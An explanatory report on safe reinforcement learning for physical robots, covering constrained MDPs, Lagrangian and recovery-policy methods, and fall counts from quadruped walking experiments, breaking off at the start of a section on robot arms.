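# Safe reinforcement learning on physical robots, and whether it improves on standard reinforcement learning

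## Safe and standard reinforcement learning for robots, and how to compare them

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns a task by trial and error, using a numerical score, called the reward, as feedback. On a robot, each trial is a physical movement, and some movements end in a fall, a collision or a stripped gearbox. Safe reinforcement learning methods are designed to keep such events rare. *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2015) defines the field as learning policies that maximise expected reward where it matters to respect safety constraints "during the learning and/or deployment processes". Under this definition, a method may respect the constraints during training, after deployment, or both.

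A robot's state includes its joint angles, its speed and the positions of nearby objects. When the robot takes an action, such as applying a torque to each motor, its state changes and it receives a reward, a number that its designers have programmed, such as the metres walked or 1 for a successful grasp. The policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that turns what the robot observes into its next action. Training adjusts the policy so that the total reward over a trial rises on average. Engineers who have an accurate model of how actions move the robot can often plan with classical control methods instead. Ibarz, Tan and colleagues (2020) explain in *How to Train Your Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a review of their own robot experiments at Google and elsewhere, that reinforcement learning is for cases where nobody has such a model.

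A robot has to try new actions to find better ones, and the usual way to make it explore is to add random noise to its actions. This is harmless in a simulator, where the program resets the robot after each fall. Ibarz and colleagues trained a small four-legged robot, the Minitaur, to walk in simulation within two to three hours. But a policy trained in a simulator usually works badly on the physical robot (the sim-to-real gap), which is one reason to train on hardware. On hardware, random noise produces jerky motions that wear out motors and gearboxes, and a robot that has not yet learned to balance falls repeatedly. García and Fernández point out that random exploration also takes no account of risk, so an action that topples the robot is as likely to be chosen as any other.

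### A limit on harm, and a price for it

The commonest way to write safety into the learning problem is the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. A Markov decision process is the mathematical name for the loop of states, actions and rewards, with the assumption that the next state depends only on the present state and action. The constrained version, which the mathematician Eitan Altman set out in a 1999 book, adds a second number called cost (for instance 1 for every fall and 0 otherwise) and a limit $d$:

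$$\max_\pi \; J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le d$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, $J(\pi)$ is its average total reward, and $J_C(\pi)$ is its average total cost. Both totals usually include a discount factor $\gamma$, slightly below 1, which gives later steps less weight.

The Lagrangian method turns this into an unconstrained problem by charging for cost at a price $\lambda$, the Lagrange multiplier:

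$$\mathcal{L}(\pi,\lambda) = J(\pi) - \lambda\,\bigl(J_C(\pi) - d\bigr)$$

For any fixed $\lambda$ this is ordinary reinforcement learning with the reward reduced by $\lambda$ times the cost, so any standard algorithm can handle it. The algorithm then adjusts the price. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, give the usual rule, in which $\alpha$ is a step size and the price never drops below zero:

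$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\bigl(0,\; \lambda + \alpha\,(J_C(\pi) - d)\bigr)$$

The price rises while the policy exceeds the limit and falls while it has room to spare.

A small example shows the benefits and limits of this approach. Suppose a walking robot has two gaits. With gait A, it earns a reward of 10 per trial and falls 0.3 times per trial on average. With gait B, it earns 8 and falls 0.05 times. The limit is 0.1 falls per trial. After the penalty for falls, the gaits score as follows.

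| Price per fall ($\lambda$) | Gait A: $10 - 0.3\lambda$ | Gait B: $8 - 0.05\lambda$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 8.0 |
| 4 | 8.8 | 7.8 |
| 8 | 7.6 | 7.6 |
| 12 | 6.4 | 7.4 |

Gait A scores higher when the penalty per fall is below 8, and gait B scores higher when it is above 8. A alone falls 0.3 times per trial, which exceeds the limit of 0.1, while B alone falls only 0.05 times. A policy that picks A at random with probability 0.2, and B otherwise, falls on average $0.2 \times 0.3 + 0.8 \times 0.05 = 0.1$ times per trial, exactly the limit, and earns an average reward of 8.4. This is the best policy for this CMDP. It illustrates Altman's result, reported by Kushwaha and colleagues, that the best policy under constraints may have to choose at random.

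Over a hundred trials with the mixed policy, the expected number of falls is ten, six of them in the twenty trials with gait A. The robot stays within its limit even though it uses gait A, which is six times as likely to cause a fall as the other gait, in one trial out of five. A limit on expected cost therefore permits occasional dangerous trials, which may be acceptable for a knee-high robot on a mat but not for an arm working next to a person.

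The robot falls more often early in training than the long-run average suggests. Suppose the penalty for a fall starts at zero, the step size is 1, and each update uses the true fall rates. The robot begins with gait A, and each trial adds 0.2 to the penalty, so it takes 40 trials to reach 8. The expected number of falls in those trials is 12, while the limit would have allowed 4. After that, the penalty hovers around 8, because one trial with A raises it by 0.2 and four trials with B bring it back down. The long-run mixture of gaits is right, but training never settles on a single policy that is right by itself.

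Real algorithms do this too. Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024), in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*, point out that earlier guarantees for this class of algorithm let a violation in one trial cancel against extra caution in another. In the example, gait A overshoots the limit by 0.2 and four trials of gait B undershoot it by 0.05 each, so the recorded violation is zero. Müller and colleagues count only the overshoots, because driving carefully tomorrow does not undo crashing into a wall today. They also add terms to the Lagrangian that damp the oscillation, and prove that total overshoot then grows more slowly than the number of trials. The proof covers problems small enough to list every state, which excludes a walking robot. *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* (2025) distinguishes three kinds of limit, from strictest to loosest: those that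 hold at every step, in every episode, or only on balance across episodes. Even the second kind allows a policy that chooses randomly between A and B before each trial, with the odds set so that *expected* falls are always 0.1, although the robot falls just as often as when the algorithm oscillates between the two gaits.

When the multiplier is exactly 8, the two gaits and every mixture of them score the same, so knowing the right multiplier does not tell the robot which mixture to use. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) shows that for some constrained tasks no fixed weighting of the rewards will produce the desired policy. Its example is a robot that must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much of the remaining time as possible between them. The paper's method gives the policy the current multiplier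 as an extra input and keeps updating the multiplier after training, so a robot built this way would keep switching gaits in service.

More recent work often replaces the single Lagrange multiplier, which sets the weight on safety violations, with one that varies by state, so that a fall near a staircase can be penalised more than a fall on carpet. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a neural network to set the multipliers and adds a quadratic penalty because such networks are unstable to train. *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025) instead applies state-dependent multipliers to the distance between the robot's policy and the behaviour of a human operator who steps in to correct it.

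### The first version for deep networks

Altman's theory gives exact answers when the problem is small and the model known, but neural-network policies needed a different method. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) introduced the first general algorithm that aimed to keep such a policy within its limits, or close to it, at every update and not only at the end of training. Each update runs the current policy for a batch of trials and estimates how small changes in the network's weights would alter reward and cost. It then makes the change that raises reward most while keeping the estimated cost under the limit and the new policy within a set distance $\delta$ of the old one. The algorithm recalculates the multiplier at each update instead of letting it rise gradually. If the policy is so far over the limit that no allowed change would bring it back under,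 the update ignores reward and only reduces cost.

The guarantee is a bound on how far one update can overshoot:

$$J_C(\pi_{\text{new}}) \le d + \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\;\gamma\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the largest change in expected cost, over all states, from letting the new policy choose one action in place of the old. With $\delta = 0.01$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, the second term is about $1{,}400\,\epsilon$. If cost is at most 1 per step, its discounted total cannot exceed 100, so under these settings the bound adds no information once $\epsilon$ passes roughly 0.07. The support for the algorithm therefore comes mostly from its experiments.

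Those were all in simulation. Achiam and colleagues trained a point mass, a four-legged "ant" and a simple humanoid to run in a wide circle without leaving a narrower safe zone, and trained the first two to collect apples while avoiding bombs. A standard algorithm with no constraint exceeded the limits on unsafe events. An algorithm with a multiplier that adjusted during training usually ended within the limits but exceeded them on the way. The ant stayed within its limit until about the 350th update, when it learned to run, and unsafe events then increased faster than the multiplier could adjust. Starting the multiplier at 1,000 kept the point mass safe but could greatly reduce its reward. Constrained policy optimization brought unsafe events close to the limit early and kept them there. Fixed penalties worked badly in the ant's circle task, where a penalty weight of 1 led to a huge number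 of unsafe events and a weight of 5 kept the ant from learning to earn any reward. The two-gait example has the same abrupt change at a penalty weight of 8, and on a real task nobody knows beforehand which weight will trigger it.

Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, nevertheless say that the algorithm has no theoretical safety guarantee during or after training. This conflicts with the bound less than it seems to, because the bound applies to an idealised update. Achiam and colleagues say that the practical version can take a bad step and violate the limits.

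### Four families of method

All of these algorithms use constrained optimisation, which changes what training aims for. Ibarz and colleagues used it on legged robots, with limits on how far the body could roll and pitch. In their experience, it usually works better than subtracting a penalty from the reward, because a constraint that is already satisfied does not affect the policy and so does not interfere with the task. They also found that very tight limits restrict exploration and can slow learning. On hardware, the weakness of these methods is that the robot has to fall to learn to avoid falling, unless it has other data to learn from.

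Filters and shields check each action before it reaches the motors, without changing the learning objective. If the policy outputs more torque than the arm can bear, the filter substitutes the nearest allowed torque. More elaborate filters predict where an action would lead, using a model of the robot or a control barrier function (a measure of how close the robot is to the edge of its safe region). Shields use a formal specification to determine which actions are allowed. Both methods provide protection from the first trial, as long as their rules and models are correct. A geometric model of the arm and its surroundings, for example, gives no protection against objects missing from the model.

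A recovery policy is a second policy that takes over when danger is near. In the walking experiments of Ibarz and colleagues, one policy walked, another stood the robot up again, and a learned predictor of falls (a safety critic) determined which policy controlled the robot. All three could learn at the same time, and this greatly reduced falls during training. The predictor needs examples of danger to learn from, which someone must collect beforehand or the robot must generate early in training.

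The last family is safe exploration with a learned model. It starts from a policy that engineers already know is safe and tries other behaviour only as the data allow. *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (2021) describes a clean theoretical version, in which the algorithm keeps a pessimistic estimate of how unsafe each policy is. At first the estimates are so loose that no policy meets the safety limit, so the robot repeats the known safe one. After enough episodes, similar policies also meet the limit, and the robot can begin to improve. The early episodes therefore improve only the model, and the method requires a safe policy to start from.

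García and Fernández divide the field more coarsely, into methods that change the objective and methods that change the exploration. Constrained optimisation changes the objective, and the other three families mostly change the exploration, though practitioners combine the families freely.

### Safe while learning, or safe when finished

*Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) argues that robots need safety during learning, so that the hardware survives, and in the finished controller, so that someone can certify it for work around people. When a policy trains in a simulator, falls do no damage, so only its later behaviour matters. Conversely, a safety filter that stays on throughout training can protect the robot completely but leave a policy that has never learned to avoid danger without it.

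The theory shows the same split. Among the algorithms that Wachi and colleagues catalogue for limits on expected cost, several have a proof of safety after convergence but none for the period before it. Filter-type methods that check every step more often have proofs for both periods, under assumptions about the model. The form of the limit matters as much as the timing. Brunke and colleagues distinguish constraints that always hold, constraints that hold with a stated probability, and constraints that the method only encourages. They put limits on expected cost in the last class, which is the weakest. For example, a robot that kept to a limit of 0.1 expected falls per trial could still be expected to fall up to 50 times over 500 training trials.

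### What standard training already includes

The formal objective of standard reinforcement learning is only to maximise reward, but almost everyone who runs it on a robot adds safeguards. Laboratories ordinarily use joint limits, a boundary that the arm may not cross, low-level controllers that yield on contact, and an emergency stop. Papers often mention these only in passing.

In the grasping experiments reviewed by Ibarz and colleagues, seven robot arms learned to pick objects out of bins, working around the clock with one human operator. They reached 96 per cent success on objects they had never seen. The learning algorithm had no safety constraint, but the robots chose actions by sampling candidates and rejecting unsafe ones, such as any that would move the gripper outside the space above the bin. By a strict definition, that is a safety filter. The same review describes caps on arm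 speed, force sensors that stop the arm on impact, exploration noise smoothed to reduce wear on the gearboxes, and checks on power, torque and acceleration that shut the robot down. Most robot learning experiments at the time also had a person standing by to stop the robot.

"Standard" is therefore best read as training for task reward alone, within whatever fixed engineering limits the laboratory puts on every run. A safety method has to improve on that baseline, not on an unprotected robot. Where the box and the force stop already prevent most of the damage, even an excellent method can prevent little more. Walking is a harder case because a box can't stop a legged robot from falling.

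### How to tell whether a safety method helped

The first point of comparison in each case is whether the robot had fewer safety violations while learning. The answer depends on whether violations are counted per hour or in total. A cautious robot may fall less often per hour but just as many times in total, because it takes longer to learn the task.

The second question is whether the final policy is better or worse. A constraint removes options, so in theory the best constrained policy never gets more reward than the best unconstrained one (8.4 against 10 in the example of the two gaits). But training on a real robot stops long before it finds the best policy. A robot that stays upright gathers more useful experience than one that keeps falling, and this can outweigh the lost options. A tight limit can also keep the robot from discovering the faster gait. Only an experiment can show which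 effect is larger.

Comparisons must count human work as well as robot-hours. People reset the scene, repair the hardware, collect the earlier data, build the simulator and tune the safety method. This effort can be the tightest limit. Ibarz and colleagues recall two experiments, one with a hockey puck and one with a walking robot, in which people had to put everything back by hand after each attempt. Both ended at fewer than a thousand trials because the people resetting them had begun to get back pain. A method that halves the number of falls but needs a month of engineering may be worthwhile for an expensive robot but not for a cheap one.

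A fair test gives both methods the same robot, task, prior data and number of robot-hours, with the same background safeguards and the same definition of a violation. Prior data is the easiest of these to get wrong. If the safe method starts with a thousand recorded failures or a working controller and the standard method starts with neither, the comparison also measures the effect of that head start. Achiam and colleagues similarly gave the algorithm they compared against the same kind of policy update as their own. A fair test also tunes the standard method's penalty for falls carefully, since the results depended heavily on whether it was 1 or 5.

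Repeated runs matter because the same algorithm can produce very different policies each time it is run. Achiam and colleagues ran each simulated comparison five or ten times. On hardware, a single run can take days, and the machine changes during that time. Ibarz and colleagues found that wear on the gripper's fingers lowered one policy's success by 5 per cent within as few as 800 grasps. If all the standard runs come first, the safe runs use worn fingers. Ibarz and colleagues therefore recommend A/B testing, which in practice means alternating the two methods on the same machine.

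Small numbers of trials can be especially misleading about safety. Gait B, which falls once in twenty trials on average, has about a one in five chance of completing thirty trials without falling. Thirty trials without a fall therefore cannot show that a policy is safe, and can barely distinguish a good safety method from luck.

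## Four-legged robots that learned to walk on the floor

Walking is a good test for safe reinforcement learning because a fall is easy to recognise. In four experiments between 2018 and 2022, researchers trained four-legged robots on real floors, twice with a safety method and twice without. No team completed both kinds of training on the same robot, so the comparison relies on fall counts, how often a person had to step in, and simulations that some of the teams also ran.

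### Two hours with a person standing by

In *Learning to Walk via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Haarnoja, Ha and colleagues taught a Minitaur to walk from scratch in about two hours. To their knowledge, this was the first time a four-legged robot had learned to walk through deep reinforcement learning on hardware, without practice in a simulator.

Their algorithm, soft actor-critic, trains two kinds of network: an actor, which is the policy, and a critic, which estimates how much reward will follow from an action. Training shifts the actor towards actions with higher estimates. Both learn from stored experience, so the robot does not need a fresh batch of trials for every update. The algorithm also adds a bonus for randomness, which keeps the robot trying new movements. Engineers previously had to tune the size of this bonus for each task, and each attempt takes hours on a physical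 robot. Haarnoja and colleagues instead set a minimum for the average randomness and used a Lagrange multiplier to adjust the bonus to meet it. The experiment therefore did use constrained optimisation, but it constrained how varied the robot's actions were, not whether it fell.

The team used ordinary engineering to protect the robot from damage. The motors followed their commands loosely, so the legs gave way on contact, and the team smoothed the robot's actions for the first 50 trials. The reward counted metres walked and subtracted fixed penalties for jerky motion and for two common failures, leaning to one side and folding the front legs under the body.

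Training took about 400 trials of up to ten seconds each. With the finished policy, the robot walked at 0.32 metres per second and recovered from pushes in all ten tests. It also coped with a slope, wooden blocks and steps, although it had trained only on flat ground.

The 400 trials add up to about 53 minutes of motion, less than half of the two hours. A person had to reset the robot whenever it fell or ran out of floor, and at its final speed it covered about three metres per trial. Haarnoja and colleagues do not say how many resets there were, but a follow-up study by several of the same researchers reports hundreds. Haarnoja and colleagues named the two most critical remaining problems as the dependence on manual resets and the lack of a safety layer, which they thought learning on bigger robots would require. For future work, they proposed policies that take safety into account and learn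 to reset the robot on their own.

### A limit on tilt and a robot that walks back

Ha, Xu and colleagues (2020) worked on both problems in *Learning to Walk in the Real World with Minimal Human Effort*, again with a Minitaur.

To stay in its training area, the robot learned several walking directions in parallel, with a separate policy for each. Before every trial, a simple program checks where the centre of the area is and selects the policy that should move the robot towards it. If the centre is behind the robot, it practises walking backwards. This works only if a half-trained policy already moves the robot roughly the right way, and after 10 to 20 trials a policy usually moved it at least a centimetre in that direction. Strictly alternating between forwards and backwards would not work, because the robot may learn one direction faster and drift out of the area.

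A trial also ends early if the robot is about to cross the boundary. The algorithm counts no further reward after a fall, but at the boundary it adds an estimate of the reward the robot would have received by walking on. Otherwise the robot would learn that walking well is a mistake when it leads towards the edge.

To reduce falls, Ha and colleagues set limits on how far the body may tilt. The safety margin at each moment is

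$$f = \min\bigl(15^\circ - |\text{pitch}|,\;\; 30^\circ - |\text{roll}|\bigr)$$

where pitch is tilt forwards or backwards and roll is tilt to the side. The policy maximises reward while keeping the expected margin at or above zero. One critic estimates future reward, $Q$, and another estimates the future safety margin, $S$. Training then favours actions with a high value of $Q + \lambda S$, where $\lambda$ is the Lagrange multiplier. The margin starts to shrink as soon as the body leans, so the robot gets a signal well before it falls.

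But this limit, too, applies only to an average, so a robot can satisfy it and still fall over. If the body pitches by 5° for nine steps and by 60° on the tenth, the margin is 10° nine times and −45° once, and the average is still positive, at 4.5°.

On a flat area of 5 by 2 metres, the Minitaur learned to walk forwards and backwards in 1.5 hours. Two of the three runs needed no human help, and the third needed two manual resets because the robot got stuck in a corner. Learning took 5.5 hours on a soft mattress and 4.5 hours on a doormat full of crevices. People had to reset the robot 20 to 30 times on these surfaces, which Ha and colleagues attributed mostly to the smaller training area.

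Manual resets dropped from hundreds to almost none, which is a big improvement, but the limit on tilt may have had little to do with it. Ha and colleagues had also written a controller that stood the robot up after a fall, so nobody had to reset it by hand. Standing up took a little over 12 seconds, longer than a whole trial. The choice of walking direction dealt with the other main reason for resets. The new system also learned from less data, which they credit to updating the policy after every step instead of after every trial. Manual resets are a good measure of human labour, but a robot that can stand up may fall many times without needing one.

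For the effect of the constraint itself, the evidence comes from a simulated Minitaur, which Ha and colleagues trained five times under each condition. With the constraint, it fell about 40 times before it had learned to walk. With no constraint or penalty, it fell over 100 times. A fixed penalty with a weight of 1 led to even fewer falls than the constraint, while a weight of 100 hurt the robot's walking. The constraint is therefore not the safest option for someone who already knows the right penalty. Its advantage is that nobody has to search for that penalty, a search that would itself cause many falls on a physical robot. (The same simulations isolate the benefit of learning several directions, which cut departures from the training area to between 5 and 10 per cent of their former number.)

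### A second controller that takes over before a fall

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Legged Locomotion*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) gave the Unitree A1 robot a recovery policy. The A1 is a commercial four-legged robot with 12 motorised joints. It weighs 12.7 kilograms, nearly twice as much as the Minitaur.

The learning policy chose features of the gait, such as how often the robot stepped and how far apart it put its feet. A model predictive controller, which plans ahead with an approximate physical model of the robot, then calculated the torque for each motor. The robot therefore started with a working trot, which learning only had to modify.

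The recovery policy takes over as soon as any of these conditions holds:

- the body is lower than 20 or higher than 30 centimetres;
- it tilts by more than 15° in any direction;
- it moves sideways faster than 0.5 metres per second;
- it rolls faster than about 29° per second.

These limits leave some room for a rescue, since the experimenters count a fall only when the body drops below 10 centimetres. The full method returns control to the learning policy only if the physical model predicts that the robot would stay within all the limits for the next few steps under that policy. Without this check, control could keep switching between the two policies, and the learner would get little useful practice.

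The algorithm also subtracts 1 from the reward for every step under the recovery policy, and it records the action that the learner proposed, even if the recovery policy took a different one. Over time, the learner should come to avoid the states that trigger the recovery policy.

On the real robot, predicting ahead took too much computation, so the recovery policy instead kept control for one second each time it took over. For this policy, the team used a model predictive controller they had tuned in simulation rather than a trained network, because it worked better on the hardware.

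Yang and colleagues report that their robot trained for 45 minutes on an efficient gait without falling or needing a manual reset, and then used 34 per cent less energy than with its standard trot. The share of steps under the recovery policy dropped from 20 per cent to almost none. The robot also trained for 29 minutes on a "catwalk" gait without falling, and ended with its feet 40.9 per cent closer together than usual. In 28 minutes of balancing on two diagonally opposite legs, it fell fewer than five times. The balancing policy had already learned to make two hops in a row in simulation, and it improved to as many as four on the floor. However, the recovery policy still controlled 67.5 per cent of the steps at the end, so it is hard to tell how well the learner could balance alone.

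These runs are too short to rule out occasional falls. A robot that fell four times an hour on average would still have a 5 per cent chance of getting through 45 minutes without falling. The fall counts also exclude any falls during preparation, when the team ran a random policy on the physical A1 and adjusted the limits until they prevented falls.

Yang and colleagues did not complete an unconstrained run on the same robot. They explain that the standard methods could not collect even ten trials without a fall, and each update for the efficient gait and the catwalk needed ten. This suggests that an unprotected robot would have fallen often. That would have made the comparison laborious but not impossible, since the Minitaur of 2018 fell and carried on training, with a person to pick it up. The team did start the catwalk task with a rival method that relies on a learned safety critic. Like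 their own method, it had no falls before the first update, but its recovery policy was in control for 75.6 per cent of the steps, against 6.8 per cent with theirs, and such heavy protection slows learning.

Yang and colleagues could run the full comparison in simulation, where their method averaged 48.6 per cent fewer falls than the alternatives across four tasks. Making the method more cautious reduced falls further, but the effect on reward depended on the kind of caution. On the catwalk task, predicting 20 steps ahead instead of none cut falls from 551 to 204 and hardly changed the reward. Tightening the limits on sideways speed and roll speed cut falls only from 335 to 275 and reduced the reward by more than half. The version on the physical robot did not predict ahead, so it lacked the protection that hardly affected the reward.

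### Twenty minutes without a safety method

In *A Walk in the Park*, Smith, Kostrikov and Levine (2022) trained an A1 to walk from scratch in 20 minutes. They used no safety constraint, no recovery policy to prevent falls and no simulated experience for the walking policy. All four runs on flat ground succeeded, and so did runs on a mattress, a lawn, a layer of bark and a hiking trail.

Part of the explanation is that the algorithm learns more from each step. Smith and colleagues updated the critic 20 times per action, whereas standard soft actor-critic updates it once. Because the critic learns partly from its own predictions, updating it this often can make its overestimates grow. Normalising the values inside the network limits this. In simulation, the robot needed about 30,000 steps to reach the target speed with 20 updates per action and no regularisation, and several forms of regularisation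 reduced that number. An efficient implementation completed all 20 updates on a laptop in the twentieth of a second between actions.

The controller mattered at least as much. The policy set a target angle for each joint, and the team allowed only targets within 0.2 to 0.4 radians (about 11 to 23 degrees) of a default pose. Without these limits, the simulated robot made no progress at all. A default pose with more deeply bent legs led to fewer failures on the real robot. The damping, which resists fast joint movement, had to be high enough to keep the robot stable but low enough to let it reach the target speed. These settings restrict what the robot can do, as a safety constraint would, but the team chose them by hand and kept them fixed throughout training.

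Some methods of protecting the robot slow its learning. Haarnoja and colleagues smoothed their robot's early actions, and Ha and colleagues filtered motor commands throughout training to reduce wear. Smith and colleagues found in simulation that this kind of filter made learning less efficient, because the effect of an action then also depends on earlier actions.

The researchers let the robot fall, but made falls less damaging and easier to recover from. Foam tiles covered the laboratory floor, and the robot wore a protective shell. A trial ended when the body tilted by more than 30°, and a policy from the team's earlier work then stood the robot up again. People still had to lift the robot and turn it round when it reached the edge of the training area. The algorithm gave no reward while the robot's feet were off the ground.

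The robot learned to balance anyway. It earned up to 1 point per step for walking at the right speed, and a fall ended the trial, so it could earn no more points. Within ten minutes it took large steps but could not keep its balance, and after about 15 minutes it moved more cautiously and stayed up. This implicit penalty for falling works only if the reward measures the right thing. In early experiments, the team measured forward speed relative to the robot's body, and the robot learned to dive onto its head, because a body tipping over moves fast in the direction it faces. Measuring speed along the ground solved the problem.

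| Experiment | Robot | Measures against falls | Learning time | Falls on hardware | Human help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haarnoja and colleagues | Minitaur | Fixed penalties in the reward | 2 hours | No count | Hundreds of resets |
| Ha and colleagues | Minitaur | Limit on average tilt | 1.5 hours for two directions | No count | 0, 0 and 2 resets in three runs on flat ground |
| Yang and colleagues | A1 | Recovery policy | 28 to 45 minutes per task | 0, 0 and fewer than 5 | No resets in two of three tasks |
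| Smith and colleagues | A1 | Restricted joint angles | 20 minutes | No count | Lifting and turning the robot |

Only Yang and colleagues counted falls on the physical robot, so the results on the A1 do not show how many falls the recovery policy prevented. Smith and colleagues remark that their robot fell much less often on the mattress than on flat ground, which implies a fair number of falls on flat ground. Their robot also had a harder start, because it had no working trot to build on, but an easier goal, because ordinary walking leaves more room for error than a catwalk gait. Their success shows that a robot of this size can fall repeatedly and still learn quickly.

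### Back to the simulator

*SafeExplorer* (Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues, 2026) reports that walking controllers usually learn through hundreds of thousands of trials in massively parallel simulation, though further training on the real robot has become common. The paper fixes a flaw in how robots learn when a recovery policy sometimes takes over.

The flaw affects algorithms such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which make an action more likely if it led to more reward than expected. This assumes that the learner chose the action the robot took. Suppose the learner chooses to lean further to the left, but the recovery policy takes over, steps sideways and saves the robot. If the algorithm records the learner's action with the good outcome, it makes leaning more likely. The penalty that Yang and colleagues subtract for each rescue only roughly offsets this.

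The usual remedy is to weight each step by how likely the learner was to take the same action, relative to the recovery policy. But many recovery policies always choose one fixed action in a given state, so there is no probability density to divide by. Daneshmand and colleagues leave the recovery steps out of the sum instead:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\Bigl(\sum_{t\,:\,s_t \in \text{safe region}} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\Bigr)\, R\Bigr]$$

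Here $\theta$ stands for the weights of the learner's network, $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the probability density with which the learner picks action $a_t$ in state $s_t$, and $R$ is the total reward of the trial. The probability of a whole trial is a product of factors from the learner, the recovery policy and the physics of the robot. Taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum. Only the learner's terms depend on $\theta$, so the gradient of the other terms is zero. A rescue still affects learning through $R$, but the learner gets no credit or blame for the recovery policy's actions.

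The complete method also calculates the value of states under the recovery policy from what actually happened next, and trains the learner to imitate recovery actions only from successful rescues. A simulated Unitree Go1, another four-legged robot with 12 joints, fell about 17,500 times in training with standard PPO and about 830 times with SafeExplorer, a 21-fold reduction. SafeExplorer also achieved a better final reward. On two simpler simulated bodies, it reduced falls 43-fold and 255-fold.

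However, the Go1 also fell about 5,500 times while the recovery policy was being trained, before SafeExplorer's training began. Counting falls from recovery training, the reduction on the Go1 is only 2.8-fold, and the other two reductions shrink to 2.0-fold and 21.3-fold. The recovery policy can be reused in many later runs, so these falls need not be repeated each time. But a weak recovery policy can cause more falls than having none. On a simulated two-legged walker, weak recovery policies led to about three times as many falls as standard PPO.

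Constrained optimisation did badly on the same simulated robot, the Go1. With Achiam and colleagues' constrained policy optimisation, the robot fell about 37,000 times, more than with unconstrained PPO. The limit was 0.05 falls per trial, but the final rate was 0.96. A method adapted from Yang and colleagues did better than PPO, but the robot still fell about 2,300 times with the best-tuned version.

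None of this took place on a physical robot. The Go1 runs lasted 16 million steps, which would take a real robot 44 hours of continuous motion, while Smith and colleagues needed 20,000 steps on the A1. Even SafeExplorer's 830 falls would average about 19 per hour. Daneshmand and colleagues say they are presenting a better learning update, not a practical way to train on hardware.

### What a fall has to cost

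A safety method pays for itself when $n \times c > m$, where $n$ is the number of falls it prevents, $c$ is the cost of each fall, and $m$ is the cost of setting up and running the method.

Simulations by Ha and colleagues suggest that $n$ is about 60 for the Minitaur, the difference between 100 falls and 40. If a controller can stand the robot up in 12 seconds, avoiding those 60 falls saves 12 minutes. The limit on tilt needs little more than a second critic and a multiplier, so it may be worth adding even for that small saving. A recovery policy that takes an engineer a 40-hour week to build and tune would have to save 40 minutes for each of the 60 falls to make up for that time. A fall that only interrupts training does not take that long to recover from, but one that breaks parts can.

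Foam tiles, a protective shell and the ability to stand up all reduce $c$, and keep doing so in every later experiment with that robot. This is why standard training was enough for Smith and colleagues. For a small robot learning an ordinary gait on soft ground, these measures are probably more worthwhile than a recovery policy.

Falls become much more damaging as robots get larger. A robot that is twice as long, wide and tall weighs about eight times as much and falls from twice the height, so it hits the ground with about 16 times the energy, while the cross-section of its limbs is only four times as large. Haarnoja and colleagues therefore had good reason to expect that bigger robots would need a safety layer. Balancing on two legs or walking with the feet close together causes many more falls than ordinary walking, so a recovery policy can be useful for these tasks even on an A1, especially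 if the laboratory already has a controller that can keep the robot upright.

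## A surgical arm and a USB plug guarded by a recovery policy

On a walking robot, a recovery policy can take over when the body tilts, drops or drifts past a fixed limit, as in the experiments of Yang and colleagues. Such limits are harder to write for an arm that works among objects and sees them through a camera, because the danger of a movement depends on where the obstacles are, how the gripper holds the object and what the arm does next. So in two experiments on real arms, researchers trained a network to estimate danger and used its estimates to trigger the recovery policy. The first, in 2020, used a surgical robot, and the second, in 2026, used an arm that plugs in a USB connector. Each team also ran standard training on the same arm, so their results give more evidence than the walking experiments about what a recovery policy changes.

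### Estimating the risk of an action

Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*, described the kind of safety critic on which both arm experiments build. Each recorded state has a cost $c_t$, which is 1 if the state is a violation and 0 otherwise. The critic learns to satisfy a Bellman equation, which defines the value of one step in terms of the value of the next:

$$Q_{\text{risk}}(s_t,a_t) = c_t + (1-c_t)\,\gamma_{\text{risk}}\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[Q_{\text{risk}}(s_{t+1},a_{t+1})\bigr]$$

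Here $Q_{\text{risk}}$ is the estimated risk of a violation, $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the state and action at step $t$, $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over what may happen next, and $\gamma_{\text{risk}}$ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. A violation has the value 1, and nothing later counts because the trial ends there. Every other step takes its value from the step after it. As training repeats this over many recorded steps, high values spread backwards from each violation to the actions that led to it.

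The discount factor determines how early the warning comes. The surgical experiment used 0.55, so if a collision is certain, an accurate critic gives a value of 0.55 one step before it, 0.30 two steps before and 0.05 five steps before. A larger factor gives earlier warnings, but if it is too large, high values spread so widely that safe and unsafe positions become hard to tell apart.

The estimate also depends on how the robot behaves after the action. Early in training its behaviour is partly random, so a careful movement may come just before a reckless one. A critic trained on all of this data will then rate the careful movement as dangerous. Srinivasan and colleagues avoid this by training the critic on trials in which it already blocks the riskiest actions.

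Their method, safety Q-functions for reinforcement learning (SQRL), has no recovery policy. The robot first practises an easier task in a setting where failures do little harm. On the real task, the algorithm samples several actions from the policy, discards those whose risk is above a threshold and picks from the rest. If none is safe enough, it takes the least risky one. A Lagrange multiplier also pushes the policy towards safer actions.

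Srinivasan and colleagues tested SQRL only in simulation. A simulated Minitaur that had learned to walk at 0.3 metres per second was trained to walk at 0.4. During this training it fell in about 5 per cent of cases with SQRL, and about three times as often with standard training. It also performed better in the end with SQRL. A simulated hand that had to turn a cube dropped it less often with SQRL than with standard training, but turned it less well because the critic had made the hand too cautious.

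### A separate policy for getting out of danger

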